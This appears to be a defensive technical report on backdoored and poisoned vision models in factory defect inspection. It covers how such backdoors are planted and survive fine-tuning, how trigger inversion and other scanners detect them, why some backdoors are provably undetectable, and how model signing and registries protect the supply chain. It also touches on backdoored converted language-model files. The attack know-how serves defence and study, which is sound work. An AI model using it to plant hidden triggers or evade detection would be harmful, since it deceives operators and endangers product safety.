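A plant may want to use a backbone in a model that locates defects. Older backdoors often fail in such models because they link the answer to the trigger combined with the rest of the image, while a detector judges one region at a time. In *Pre-trained Trojan Attacks for Visual Recognition* (2023; journal version 2025), Liu, Zhang and colleagues showed that a backdoor can survive this change of task. They put backdoors into ImageNet classifiers, then fine-tuned the classifiers for object detection and for segmentation, which marks an object's exact outline.

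The attacker only needs to alter a small part of the training images, or to fine-tune a clean public model and publish the result on a page that resembles the original. When the trigger appears, the finished detector draws a box around it and reports an object that does not exist. Liu and colleagues report that the attack also worked on a large vision model and on the 3D detection used in self-driving cars.

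On an inspection line, a false object would usually mean a false reject, which costs money but does not send a bad part to a customer. In a detector that guards a robot's cell, it would stop the robot for a person who is not there. Liu and colleagues tested this kind of attack but not the more dangerous opposite, in which the trigger hides a real object. Abbasi and colleagues cite other work in which stickers or patches made popular detectors miss objects, though those attacks did not have to keep working after a change of task.

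An anomaly detector can have a backdoor too. *BadSAD* (Cheng, Xu and Yuan, 2024) describes an attack on DeepSAD, a model that learns to place normal images close together and treats anything far from them as abnormal. The attacker controls the whole training process but adds the trigger only to normal images and leaves their labels correct, so checking the labels reveals no error. Afterwards, abnormal images with the trigger, four white squares in the corners, can pass as normal. Cheng and colleagues name industrial inspection as an application, but they tested the attack on handwritten digits, small photographs and pictures of clothing, not factory images.

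They did not test PatchCore, the detector that keeps its third-party backbone frozen. It may be harder to fool with a small mark, because it scores an image by the patch whose features are farthest from those of normal training images. A mark in one corner could not hide a crack elsewhere unless it changed the features at the crack, because the crack would still set the score.

### Wrong labels in steel inspection

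The most relevant study for a factory looks at a simpler threat, in which someone tampers with the plant's own training data. *Poisoning Object Detection Models for Surface Defect Inspection in Steel Manufacturing* (2026) trained a popular detection model on industrial photographs of steel and tested two kinds of tampering, one with the images and one with the labels. The attacker wanted the model to misjudge how critical a defect was, get its size wrong or miss it.

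Wrong labels could make the model seriously misjudge the size and criticality of defects, even when they affected less than 12 per cent of the training data. Altered images had little effect on accuracy, even when the attacker changed more than half of the images in a class.

This is compatible with the other studies, since the effect of altered images depends heavily on the method and the steel study did not start from a backdoored backbone. But it suggests that tampering with images is less reliable on real steel than success rates above 90 per cent on public image collections would imply. For most plants, the labels are probably the better place to start checking, because mislabelling takes no special knowledge and a tired inspector can do the same damage as an attacker.

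Wrong labels are also easier to catch than a backdoor because they make the model less accurate on ordinary parts. An acceptance test should reveal this if different people labelled the test images. If the company instead sets aside a tenth of its labelled photographs for testing, the same labelling errors will appear in both the training and test sets, and a model that has learned them will score well.

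### Extra branches in the network

An attacker can also put a backdoor in the network's architecture, the arrangement of its operations, instead of its weights. To do this, the attacker adds a branch that stays inactive until the trigger appears and then overrides the result.

*Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (Childress, Collyer and Knapp, 2025) explains that this kind of backdoor survives retraining because its branch does not depend on anything the network has learned. The paper cites an experiment by Langford and colleagues, who replaced all the weights of two backdoored networks with random ones and retrained them on clean ImageNet photographs. The backdoor in the architecture still worked 96.2 per cent of the time, while the one in the weights worked less than 2 per cent of the time. Langford and colleagues also asked professional reviewers to examine a network with an added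 branch, and only 37 per cent noticed it.

The housing company can easily rule out this problem for its backbone if its engineers build the ResNet-50 with PyTorch's own code and load only the weights from the third-party file. The file then cannot add a branch. A supplier's finished ONNX file is riskier because it contains the whole graph of operations. But the structure of ResNet-50 is public, so a program can compare the file's graph with the standard one and list anything extra. This works less well for a supplier's own design, and a malicious compiler could still insert a branch after the check.

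A commercial scanner called Guardian has examined 4.47 million model versions on Hugging Face and raised about 352,000 alerts, some of them for suspicious branches. Childress and colleagues treat the branch alerts as suspicions because no public analysis has shown that any of the branches can be triggered.

### How trigger inversion works

Wang and colleagues proposed a way to search for a backdoor without knowing the trigger. Normally it takes a large change to make a network mistake pictures of every other class for one particular class. If a backdoor exists, a small change is enough for the attacker's class, because the trigger itself is such a change. In their notation,

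δ(t) ≤ |T| ≪ δ(i) for every other class *i*

Here δ is the smallest change that moves all images into a class, *t* is the attacker's class, and |T| is the size of the trigger. Neural Cleanse, their method, works in three steps:

1. The program picks one class and searches for the smallest patch that makes the model assign ordinary images from the other classes to it.
2. It repeats the search for every class, which gives one candidate trigger per class.
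3. It compares the sizes of the candidates. If one is far smaller than the rest, the program reports a backdoor and names that class as the target.

For the search, the program needs a formula that puts a patch on a picture. It uses a pattern Δ, which holds the colours of the patch, and a mask *m*, which gives each pixel a value between 0 and 1:

new pixel = (1 − *m*) × old pixel + *m* × Δ

Where *m* is 0 the picture stays as it is, and where *m* is 1 the patch covers it completely. The program starts with some mask and pattern and adjusts both step by step to make this sum as small as possible:

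classification error for the chosen class + λ × (sum of all mask values)

The first term falls as more images are assigned to the chosen class, and the second falls as the patch shrinks. The weight λ balances the two. In their version, Jin and colleagues set λ to 0.02, added a small term that favours smooth masks, and allowed 300 steps for each class.

For example, a classifier might have five defect types whose candidate triggers cover 900, 840, 870, 910 and 60 pixels. The median is 870. The distances from it are 30, 30, 0, 40 and 810, and their median is 30. The simplest version of the outlier test divides each distance by 30. The fifth defect type scores 27 and no other scores above 1.4, so the fifth is almost certainly a target.

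This comparison fails for the housing company's classifier, which has only two classes, "good" and "defective". The median of two sizes lies halfway between them, so both are equally far from it and always score 1. Wang and colleagues assume that most classes have no backdoor, but with two classes there is no majority to compare with. The company would have to compare the patch sizes with those from classifiers it trusts, such as one it has fine-tuned from a different backbone.

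Neural Cleanse also assumes a small trigger, but the faint pattern in the November study covers the whole image. The method flagged none of the five backdoored backbones before fine-tuning. It flagged one afterwards, but the true target was not among its five most suspicious classes. DECREE, a similar method for backbones, flagged none.

### Newer methods for CLIP and object detectors

*CLIP-Inspector* (Jindal, Anand and colleagues, 2026) adapts the search to faint triggers. It lets every pixel change, but only by up to 4 of 255 levels. For each class, it looks for a pattern that makes the model assign unrelated photographs to that class, and it flags the class if the pattern works unusually well. It needs access to the weights and about 1,000 unlabelled images.

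Jindal and colleagues report that the detector correctly classified 47 of 50 models as backdoored or clean. These were CLIP models that a service provider had adapted to a customer's task while leaving the encoders unchanged. In 97.3 per cent of the possible pairs of one backdoored and one clean model, the detector gave the backdoored one the higher suspicion score. Neural Cleanse did so in 49.5 per cent, which is no better than chance.

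Jin and colleagues adapted CLIP-Inspector to their own attack, and the adapted version found all five backdoored CLIP models. However, the tool was built for CLIP, and they report no result for ResNet-50. The standard version also cannot flag either class in a two-class model, because it raises an alarm only when a class is at least two standard deviations above the average of all classes, and with two classes neither can be more than one standard deviation away.

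Triggers are harder to find in object detectors. Cheng, Shen and colleagues explain in *ODSCAN* that a detector returns many boxes for each image, so the scanning program has to consider which boxes the attacker might target and whether the attack moves a box. *Towards Robust Object Detection* (2024) instead looks for parts of a detector that disagree with one another, then resets the weights of the suspicious part and fine-tunes the model on a few clean images. The paper reports a removal rate 90 per cent better than with fine-tuning alone, and a loss of less than 4 per cent in clean accuracy.

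*Detecting Backdoors in Object Detection via Pre-NMS Prediction Distribution Shift* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports that both approaches have trouble with attacks that affect every object in the scene at once. A detector first produces many candidate boxes and then discards duplicates. The paper's own method, DistScan, checks the classes of all these candidates instead of searching for a trigger. In a clean model, the classes occur in roughly the same proportions as in the training data. The study found that a backdoor shifts these proportions, even on images without the trigger. If 10 per cent of the marked defects in training were cracks but 30 per cent of the candidates are, the model may have a backdoor.

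DistScan correctly classified 96.99 per cent of 288 YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN detectors, 27 percentage points more than the best applicable earlier method. The main results use the threshold that worked best on those same models, so a plant should expect somewhat lower accuracy. The plant also needs to know the class proportions in the training data, which a supplier may not disclose.

In this study the attacker trained the finished detector. The study does not cover the case where a plant takes only the backbone from someone else and fine-tunes it on clean images. The model may then learn the right proportions from those images, and the warning sign could disappear.

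Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Test-Time Backdoor Detection for Object Detection Models*, look for the trigger in incoming images while the detector is running. A plant could filter images this way without knowing whether the model has a backdoor.

### What the TrojAI programme found

IARPA, the research agency of the American intelligence services, ran the largest test of such methods. Its TrojAI programme began in 2020 and had research teams examine finished models without access to the original training process. A plant that downloads a backbone is in the same position. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) summarises the results.

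The teams used two main approaches. One looks for statistical oddities in the weights without running the model. It is fast and works best on small models when the examiner has other models for comparison, but in large networks the traces of a backdoor are too faint to detect. The other, trigger inversion, needs far more computing time but was arguably the most successful approach in the programme's competitions. Methods that worked for images often failed for text and needed a lot of work to adapt.

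Reese and colleagues also describe "natural" trojans, which are accidental shortcuts like those Kauffmann and colleagues found in CLIP. An attacker can exploit them just like planted triggers. Natural trojans make it harder for a security team to tell whether anyone has tampered with a model. A quality engineer can ignore that question, since a foundry has to fix a model that passes cracked housings when they have a chalk mark, whether or not the flaw was deliberate.

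The methods the programme tested for removing backdoors can weaken them, but nobody can be sure afterwards that the model is clean. Reese and colleagues therefore advise organisations to combine safeguards, including checks of a model's origin, filters on its inputs and monitoring during use.

### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Goldwasser, Kim and two colleagues proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) that some backdoors will escape any practical test, even as methods improve. The proof relies on standard cryptographic assumptions, the same kind that online banking depends on for security.

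It has two parts. The first covers an examiner who can send images to the model and see its answers but cannot look inside. In this case, an attacker can give any model a backdoor whose trigger works like a digital signature. The model can recognise a valid trigger, but only the holder of a secret key can produce one, and no feasible number of test images will reveal the backdoor. This case applies to the plant that sends its photographs to a supplier's server.

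In the second part, the examiner has the architecture, the weights and even the training data, and still cannot tell the backdoored model from a clean one. This result covers only certain training methods that rely on randomly chosen features, where the attacker tampers with the random numbers. It does not show that someone could hide a backdoor this well in an ordinary ResNet-50.

By contrast, *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) describes a limit on hiding backdoors when the attacker can influence a model only through the labels of its training examples. The network has to learn from these examples a rule for which inputs count as triggered, and a defender with equally many labelled examples can use the same training process to learn it too. If the rule is too hard for any efficient process to learn, the attacker's training also fails to produce a backdoor.

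Experiments with four language models supported the argument. But the argument is little help to an industrial plant before an attack, because it requires examples of triggered inputs, which the plant doesn't have yet. It also doesn't cover attackers who edit the weights directly, as the publisher of a backbone can.

### Removing a backdoor

It may be possible to make a backdoor harmless without finding it. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, prove that this works under certain conditions, even for undetectable backdoors. They build on an idea called random self-reducibility. As a simple example, suppose a model is supposed to multiply numbers by 3, but 7 is a secret trigger that makes it give a wrong answer. Instead of asking for 7, the user picks a random number, say 25, and asks for 25 and for 32 (25 + 7). The user then subtracts the first answer,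 75, from the second, 96, and gets 21, the right answer for 7, without ever giving the model the trigger.

The trick works because multiplication follows a known rule that connects the answers for different inputs. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues need a comparable condition, that the true answers are close to a function with a certain mathematical structure. Nobody has shown that this holds for detecting cracks in castings. A photograph of a housing mixed with a random image is no longer a photograph of a housing, and nobody knows how to calculate the right verdict from such mixtures.

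Practical methods change the weights instead. Jin and colleagues tried three on their ResNet-50 models for satellite photographs. Fine-Pruning switches off the parts of the network that ordinary images hardly activate. MIMIC trains the network to imitate a clean one. MARTINI reconstructs possible triggers and trains the model to give the right answers for them. The table shows the attack success rate in per cent.

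| Method | Before | After the method | After more clean fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-Pruning | 87.05 | 20.13 | 47.63 |
| MIMIC, with a truly clean network to imitate | 87.05 | 0.33 | 6.70 |
| MIMIC, with a pruned network to imitate | 87.05 | 2.89 | 25.06 |
| MARTINI | 99.51 | 99.85 | 81.50 |

Pruning also cut the accuracy on ordinary photographs from 93 to 62 per cent. More fine-tuning raised it to 92 per cent but also restored much of the backdoor. A plant that cleaned a model this way and later fine-tuned it with images of a new product could reactivate the backdoor. MIMIC worked best when it had a truly clean network to imitate, but a plant with such a network could use it instead.

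A fourth method, DeDe, filters images at the input, but it rejected 79 to 89 per cent of ordinary images, which no production line could tolerate. CLIP-Inspector was again the exception. After it repaired the CLIP models, the trigger worked on 2.15 per cent of the images, about the rate expected by chance, and the models still classified 95 per cent of ordinary photographs correctly.

If the housing company has good reason to suspect its ResNet-50, the safest course is to stop using it. The company still has its own photographs and training script, so it can fine-tune a backbone from another publisher, after checking that the new file is not the same one under a different name. Training may take only a day or so. Most of the work is then repeating the acceptance test and building and checking 12 new engines.

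## What signing a model file proves

A company that replaces a suspect backbone needs to know that the new file comes from the publisher it chose. It can compare the file's hash with the one on the download page, but an attacker who can replace the file there can usually replace the hash too. A signature is harder to fake because it can only be made with a secret that only the signer has.

### How a signature works

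The signer's software creates two matching numbers, a private key and a public key. The signer keeps the private key secret and shares the public key freely. To sign a file, a program computes the file's hash and combines it with the private key to produce a signature. Anyone with the public key can check that the signature fits the hash, but only someone with the private key can make a valid signature for a different hash.

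RSA, one of the oldest methods, does this with powers and remainders. Suppose the public key consists of the numbers 3 and 33, the private key is 7, and the file's hash is 4 (real hashes are far longer):

- The signer calculates 4⁷ = 16,384 and divides it by 33. The remainder, 16, is the signature.
- The recipient calculates 16³ = 4,096 and divides it by 33. The remainder is 4, which matches the hash.

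If someone changes the file and its hash becomes 5, the check fails because the signature still gives 4. An attacker could work out the private key by factoring 33 into 3 × 11. In a real key this number usually has more than 600 digits, and there is no known practical way to factor it.

### The OpenSSF format

A model usually consists of several files, and a plant needs all of them to be the right ones. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, has published a format for signing them together, which Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, describe. Signing takes four steps:

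1. A program computes the hash of every file in the model's folder.
2. It lists the file names and hashes in a manifest.
3. It puts the manifest in a standard envelope and signs it.
4. It saves the result as a separate file, so the model itself stays unchanged.

The recipient's program checks the signature and the signer's identity, then recomputes the hashes and compares them with the manifest. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a guide from an industry group called the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), requires every component to match for the signature to be valid.

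A signature protects only the files it covers. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) describes an attack that uses the templates and settings that accompany a model, which publishers often leave unsigned. Signing the whole release and checking the signature when the model runs prevents the attack.

The housing company should therefore sign its preprocessing settings, label file and reject threshold along with the ONNX file. If the shift supervisor then raised the threshold from 0.50 to 0.70, the next signature check would fail. A plant that adjusts thresholds locally would need a new signature for each change.

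### Long-lived keys and Sigstore

A public key is only a number, so the plant also needs to know whose it is. A certificate is a signed statement that a key belongs to a particular person or organisation. Traditional certificates often last for years, and the signer has to protect the private key throughout.

Sigstore, an open-source project for signing software, avoids this by using each key only briefly. *Machine Learning Models Have a Supply Chain Problem* (Meiklejohn, Blauzvern and colleagues, 2025) describes the process. The signer logs in to an account with a provider such as Google or Microsoft, and the signer's software creates a new key pair. Sigstore's certificate authority then issues a certificate, typically valid for only 10 minutes, that ties the public key to the account. The software signs the model and sends the signature, the certificate and the model's hash to a public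 log, after which the private key is no longer needed.

The log is designed so that Sigstore cannot remove or change an entry without detection. Sigstore combines the hashes of the entries in pairs, then keeps combining the results in pairs until one hash is left. Changing any entry would change this final hash. To prove that an entry is in the log, Sigstore supplies the neighbouring hash at each level, which is about 20 hashes for a log with a million entries.

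| | Long-lived key | Sigstore |
|---|---|---|
| What the signer has to protect | a private key, often for years | the login to an account |
| Connection needed for signing | none | Sigstore's certificate authority and log |
| How a plant identifies the signer | by a public key or certificate | by the account and its provider |
| How the signer can discover misuse | by coming across a forged model | by watching the log |

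According to Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML*, the log helps stop a rogue employee from releasing models in the company's name. But this works only if someone at the company checks the log for unexpected signatures. A public log also lets competitors see when the company releases a model. The OpenSSF format allows a private Sigstore installation, which would avoid this.

### Four cases at the 12 plants

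The housing company's central team signs version 7 of its model and sends it to all 12 plants. Each plant checks the signature before it builds an engine.

At the third plant, a failing disk changes one byte of the ONNX file. The file's hash no longer matches the one in the manifest, so the check catches the error. The same check would catch an attacker who changed a single weight. Replacing the hash in the manifest would not help the attacker, because the signature covers the manifest.

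The attacker might instead delete the signature and hope that the line starts anyway. In *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving*, Kliukovkin (2026) proposes signature checks for KServe, a program that runs models on groups of servers. In strict mode, a model does not start if its signature is missing or the checking program crashes. An attacker can therefore prevent a model from starting, which Kliukovkin accepts as the lesser harm. On a casting line this means lost production, so the plant should keep a second signed copy of the model somewhere else.

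At the fifth plant, an attacker replaces the model and signs the replacement with a private email account. The signature is genuine and all hashes match, so the check catches the swap only if the plant has decided in advance whose signature to expect. To check a Sigstore signature with the OpenSSF tool, the user enters the expected account and its provider. IBM's signature verification instructions for its Granite language models, for example, give the exact IBM address to enter. A plant should not copy these details from the page where it downloads the model, because an attacker who controls the page can put another address there.

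The ninth plant's technician restores last year's backup, which contains version 6 and its signature. The central team signed version 6, so the check succeeds. Security engineers call this a rollback, and an attacker can use one to bring back a model with a known weakness. Kliukovkin points out that a different model from the same signer would also pass. The line for one housing would therefore accept the model for the other. To prevent this, Kliukovkin's design also checks the model's name and, where available, its version, but it doesn't specify how a system should determine which version is current.

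CoSAI's guide claims that signing completely eliminates the risk of a malicious hub altering a model. The claim is fair if users check the signature, but the hub could still deliver an old version that the publisher signed.

The housing company could add a freshness rule in one of two ways:

- **Highest version:** each line records the highest version it has accepted and refuses anything lower. The record has to be on another computer, or the backup will restore an old copy of it. If version 7 turns out badly, the company has to release version 6 again as version 8.
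- **Expiry date:** the central team signs a short statement such as "version 7 is current until 30 June", and the line refuses any model without a valid one. Last year's backup would contain only an expired statement about version 6. But someone has to bring each line a new statement in time.

The last case affects all 12 plants. Version 7 misses cracks near the rim because of a fault in the backbone, but the central team signed it without knowing about the fault, so every check succeeds. As Meiklejohn and colleagues write, users cannot learn from a signature alone what a model does or how its maker produced it. In its case for signing, Google (2025) also assumes that nobody has compromised the training infrastructure. In the 2020 attack on the software company SolarWinds, the attackers added their code before the company signed its product, so customers received malicious software with a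 genuine signature.

The signature is still useful once somebody discovers the fault, because it ties the faulty files to the team that released them. The manifest lists the hashes that every plant should search for.

### Signed weights and unsigned engines

The publisher's signature on a ResNet-50 file is not valid for a fine-tuned version, because fine-tuning changes the file's hash. Export and compilation then create more files that the signature doesn't cover. Checking the download therefore doesn't verify the engine on the ninth line, which might come from another model. CoSAI wants producers to sign every derived model, including fine-tuned and quantised ones.

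A signature on the engine alone proves only who signed it, even if the technician compiled the wrong ONNX file. Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, make the same point about language models, which one party often publishes and another converts to a smaller format. A dishonest converter can put a valid signature on a backdoored file.

The strongest check is to repeat the conversion and compare the hashes. This works well for ordinary software. In continuous tests, more than 96 per cent of the packages in Debian, a Linux operating system, were identical when rebuilt.

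Publishers of converted models usually leave out information that someone else would need to repeat the conversion. In August 2026, Liu and Tsai examined 198 of the 200 most downloaded GGUF repositories on Hugging Face. None recorded the build environment, such as the compiler and its settings, although 19 named the version of the conversion program. The original weights and any calibration data were available for up to 148.

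Liu and Tsai then tried to rebuild eight files from four of these repositories. With only the published information, one matched. After they added the exact precision of each block of weights and a compiler setting that affects rounding, seven matched bit for bit on a common type of processor. They never found the right environment for the eighth.

An attempt to recalculate one model's calibration data from the published text matched none of the 186 entries exactly. The typical difference was only about 0.006 per cent, but using the new values changed 141 of the converted model's 335 blocks of weights. A plant that wants to be able to repeat a conversion should therefore keep the calibration file itself.

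A TensorRT engine is probably harder to rebuild, because the compiler chooses kernels by timing them. The housing company can instead sign the build record that it keeps for each engine. Two open standards help with this. In-toto defines a format for statements that tie a file's hash to the way somebody produced it. SLSA, short for Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts, grades how well a build process protects such records from forgery. For the ninth plant, a record might contain:

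| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Output | hash of the engine |
| Inputs | hashes of the ONNX file, calibration images and timing cache |
| Process | build script, TensorRT version and precision |
| Build computer | type of processor, driver version and operating system |
| Signer | build account of the ninth plant |

An auditor can start from the engine's hash and find the ONNX file in this record. The central team's record links the ONNX file to the fine-tuned weights, and an earlier record links those weights to the backbone signed by the publisher. If one of these records is missing, the auditor can't trace the engine back any further. The company has to keep the records for as long as the engine runs, with a copy stored away from the line computer.

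A signed record can still be false, because an attacker who controls the computer at the ninth plant could compile one file and record the hash of another. SLSA's higher levels make this harder because a separate build service writes the record, and at the highest level the person who starts the build cannot access the signing key. The company could follow this approach by building engines on a dedicated machine with the same type of processor as the line uses.

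*Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle* (Sharif, 2026) proposes one chain of signed records from the training data to each answer a model gives. It is an individual Internet-Draft, which anyone can submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), and is not an IETF standard.

Under the proposal, the record of a conversion would include the conversion program's hash and the error in each layer, so users could reject a model with unusually large errors. Liu and Tsai see two weaknesses. The hash identifies the program but does not contain instructions for building an equivalent one on another computer, and an attacker can make a targeted change small enough to stay below the error limit.

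Sharif also wants model servers to sign each answer together with the hash of the weights they used. This would help a plant that sends its photographs to a supplier, because the hash would change if the supplier changed the model. But the supplier's own software would report the hash, so without security hardware to confirm it, a dishonest supplier could keep reporting the old one.

### Who signs models today

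NVIDIA has signed all the models it publishes in its NGC catalogue since March 2025. NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* demonstrates the signature check on DashCamNet, a vision model in ONNX format, so the method already works on the kind of file a factory uses. A plant that downloads another publisher's model from NGC should look for the "Signed" badge. It should also save a copy of NVIDIA's downloadable certificate for checking signatures and reuse it, since an attacker who later took over the site could replace both the model and the certificate.

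It is less clear how widely Kaggle, Google's site for sharing models and data, uses signing. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) reports that the signing format was integrated into Kaggle, but describes the work as an experiment and a prototype. In the prototype, Kaggle signs a model automatically at upload, using the uploader's Kaggle identity. The case study does not give the share of Kaggle models that are signed.

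Hugging Face lets publishers sign their changes with their own keys. According to Meiklejohn and colleagues, who cite studies from 2023 and 2024, publishers had done so for fewer than 2 per cent of the models. *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* (2024) found that outsiders could not easily check these signatures because Hugging Face did not publish its users' keys. The researchers had to rely on the website's "verified" label. These findings are old and cover only Hugging Face's own method. A publisher can also add an OpenSSF signature file to its model, as IBM does for Granite.

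A signature protects only users who check it, and there seems to be no published measurement of how often they do. Kliukovkin wrote in 2026 that checking downloads when a model starts was still manual. Sigstore's *Trusting AI Models in Kubernetes* presents a program that checks signatures automatically on groups of servers. A typical production-line computer is not part of such a group, so the supplier of the inspection software would have to build in the check.

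Model signing could run into the same problems as Python package signing. PyPI, the Python package index, used to let developers upload signatures, but few did, and users could not verify many of the signatures they found. PyPI dropped this kind of signature in 2023.

### Whether signing is worth the effort

Meiklejohn and colleagues argue that model hubs should introduce signing now because attackers already exploit the lack of it. They cite malware on Hugging Face, accounts that imitate well-known companies, and a search that found 1,681 leaked access tokens for the site. Someone with such a token could upload a malicious model under the token owner's name. Many of these attacks rely on deceiving people and are difficult to prevent, so Meiklejohn and colleagues aim to make them detectable.

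The paper also responds to the objections that open models have more urgent problems, that the tools still change too quickly, and that checking large files takes too much computing time. On changing tools, it argues that hubs can start without any change to the software for training models. On computing time, it reports that a server with 128 virtual processors hashed a 14 GB model in 0.88 seconds and took about half a second more to sign it. Checking the signature itself took 6 milliseconds.

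Slow disks can make checking slower. In Kliukovkin's tests, reading a 140 GB model again after the download added 53 per cent to the delivery time, while hashing it during the download added less than 0.1 per cent. The difference is negligible for a 98 MB ResNet-50, which a line computer hashing only 200 MB a second would check in half a second.

The objection about urgency is stronger for a factory. The housing company is probably more likely to run last year's model after a repair than to receive a forged one from a hub, and a signature check without a freshness rule would accept the old model. Most of the effort also goes into the work around signing, such as deciding who may sign and keeping 12 sets of build records.

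Signing would have helped after the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face. If publishers had signed their models with keys kept outside Hugging Face, users could have checked the models themselves, even if they had saved no hashes before the break-in.

Automatic signing at upload, as in the Kaggle prototype, gives less protection against a stolen account token. If the hub signs whatever arrives from a logged-in account, it would presumably also sign a malicious model uploaded with that token. The signature would appear in the public log, where the real owner might notice it. CoSAI recommends signing as early as possible, ideally right after training, because an insider could change the model before publication.

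CoSAI describes three levels of maturity. At the first, a company signs each model as a single item. At the second, it links a model's signature to the signatures of everything it derives from that model. At the third, signed records also describe how the company trained and tested the model, and software automatically applies the company's rules to those records. The first level would let the housing company check the ONNX file when it arrives at a plant, but the company would need the second level to connect that file to the 12 engines.

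### Lines without internet access

Signing with Sigstore requires an internet connection, which many production lines lack. This is rarely a problem because the central team signs the model in an office. Sources differ on whether a line can check a Sigstore signature offline. Meiklejohn and colleagues report that their check runs entirely offline, but Kliukovkin recommends ordinary keys or certificates for isolated sites because checking a Sigstore signature requires access to Sigstore's public services.

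The difference is probably in the preparation. The signature file already contains the certificate and the proof from the log, but the checking program also needs Sigstore's own public keys, which it normally downloads. A technician can copy these keys to the line in advance, but has to update them when Sigstore changes them. The central team may find it simpler to check the publisher's signature in the office and then sign the approved model with the company's own key, so that the lines need only one public key.

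### Certificates that expire before the machine does

An inspection station may run for 15 years, but an ordinary signing certificate might last for three. If the line checks its model's signature at every start, the expired certificate could stop production after a power cut in the fourth year, even though nobody has touched the model. An engineer under pressure may then switch the check off and forget to turn it back on.

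Sigstore's certificates expire within minutes, but its signatures remain valid because the log proves that the signer used the certificate before it expired. A timestamping service can do the same for a traditional certificate by signing a statement of when the signature existed. The checking program has to support these statements. The company should test this before relying on it, for example by setting a spare computer's clock five years ahead. Checks can also fail if the battery in an old line computer dies and the date jumps back to 2000, because the certificate will appear not to be valid yet.

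### Stolen keys

A thief with the housing company's private key can sign any model, and all 12 plants will accept it. The company can make theft harder by keeping the key in a hardware device that signs files but does not release it. The OpenSSF tool supports such devices, according to the description of *model-signing 1.1.1*. An attacker who breaks into the computer connected to the device may still get a malicious model signed, so the device should require a second person's approval.

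With Sigstore there is no permanent key to steal, but an attacker who takes over the signer's account can request a new certificate whenever the old one expires. The attacker's signatures appear in the log, so the company can find them and tell the plants which hashes to reject.

Under Sharif's draft, the owner of a stolen answer-signing key would remove it from a public list and publish a signed notice. An isolated line cannot receive either update, so a technician has to visit each one or send the update over the plant's internal network. If the company has independent timestamps, it can keep accepting models it signed before the theft. Without them, a thief can backdate a signature, so the company has to sign every approved model again with a new key. It then has to replace the public key on all 12 lines, and any line it misses will continue to accept models signed by the thief.

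## Registries and checks of what is running on the line

A valid signature shows that the housing company released a model, but not that the model belongs on a particular line. To check that, the company needs a registry, a database that lists every model version with its files, origin and approval. It also needs a way to compare the registry with what each line computer has loaded, because a repair can change what is loaded without updating the registry.

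### What a registry entry should contain

An engineer should be able to start from any model file on any line and find out where it came from and who approved it. For version 7 of the housing classifier, the entry could look like this:

| Field | Entry for version 7 |
|---|---|
| Parent | ResNet-50 from the hub, with publisher, commit and hash (b7e2…) |
| Fine-tuned weights | hash |
| ONNX file | hash |
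| Engines | 12 hashes, each with its line and build record |
| Settings | hash of a file with the preprocessing, labels and reject threshold of 0.50 |
| Validation | report number, date and the lines that the test covered |
| Approval | name of the approver, date and the products that the model may inspect |

The engine hashes matter most in daily use, because a line computer may hold no other model file. The list of lines under "Validation" keeps people from mistaking the lead plant's test for a test of all 12. The list of products lets people catch a wrong recipe.

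Reports and certificates also need a short way to refer to a model made up of several files. CoSAI suggests computing one root hash from the hashes of all the files. If the validation report includes the root hash as well as "version 7", a reader can check years later exactly which files the plant tested.

### Versions and aliases in MLflow

MLflow, an open-source program for managing models, includes a registry. The first model registered under a name becomes version 1, and each later one gets the next number. A program that loads "models:/housing/7" always gets version 7 of the model named "housing", while one that loads "models:/housing@production" gets whichever version has the alias "production" at that moment.

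Suppose all 12 lines load "housing@production" when they start, and compile an engine if the ONNX file is new. On Monday an engineer moves the alias from version 7 to version 8. According to MLflow's *Model Registry Workflows*, a program that loads a model by alias will pick up the new version the next time it runs. The purpose of an alias is to let engineers switch versions without changing the program.

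Nothing happens on Monday, because every line already has its model in memory. On Thursday the third plant restarts after a power cut, fetches version 8 and compiles an engine that nobody has tested. The other 11 lines keep running version 7, perhaps for months. Anyone who looks up "production" in the registry will find version 8 and may assume all 12 lines use it.

The company can avoid this by having each line load a fixed version number and keeping the alias for development. Somebody then has to change the number to switch a line to a different model, and the company can require a test first. If the lines keep using the alias, the company should log every move with the date and the engineer's name, because looking up an alias gives only its current target.

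MLflow also has tags, labels such as "validation_status: approved". Tags don't block anything by themselves, so an engineer can move the alias to a version still tagged "pending" unless the company adds its own check. In Google Cloud's model registry, one version must have the alias "default" at all times, according to *How to use model version aliases*. The service uses that version when a command does not name one, so a programmer who forgets the version number gets the default version and no error message.

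The example record in MLflow's guide includes the model's name, version, creation time, training run and file path, but no hash. If someone overwrites the files at that path, the version number stays the same. The housing company can add the hashes as tags. It should also restrict who can delete versions, because deletion in MLflow is permanent and an old version may be the only record of which backbone a line once used.

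### Connecting the record to the device

A registry records which model version should run on each line. When the technician at the ninth plant restores last year's backup, the registry still lists version 7 for that line, even though the line no longer runs it. Several checks can detect this mismatch, but each misses some cases.

| Check | What it measures | When | What can change afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
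| Hash at load | engine and settings files | each time the program loads a model | the copy in memory, and settings that the program reads later |
| Allowlist | whether the company approved that hash for this line and product | at the same moment | the approval, if the company withdraws the model while the line is running |
| Secure boot | signatures of the start-up software | at power-on | files that the computer opens later, usually including the model |
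| Measured boot | hashes of the start-up software, and of model files if an engineer sets this up | at power-on, or when a program opens the file | the copy in memory |
| Remote attestation | the measurements stored in a security chip | when a server requests them | anything, until the next request |

None of these checks would notice a flipped bit in a model that is already in memory.

### Hashing at load and lists of approved hashes

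Checking the hash at load takes only a few lines of code in the inspection program. The program reads the engine file into memory, hashes those bytes and starts the model only if the hash matches the expected one. It should read the file only once, because someone could replace the file between a first read for hashing and a second read for loading.

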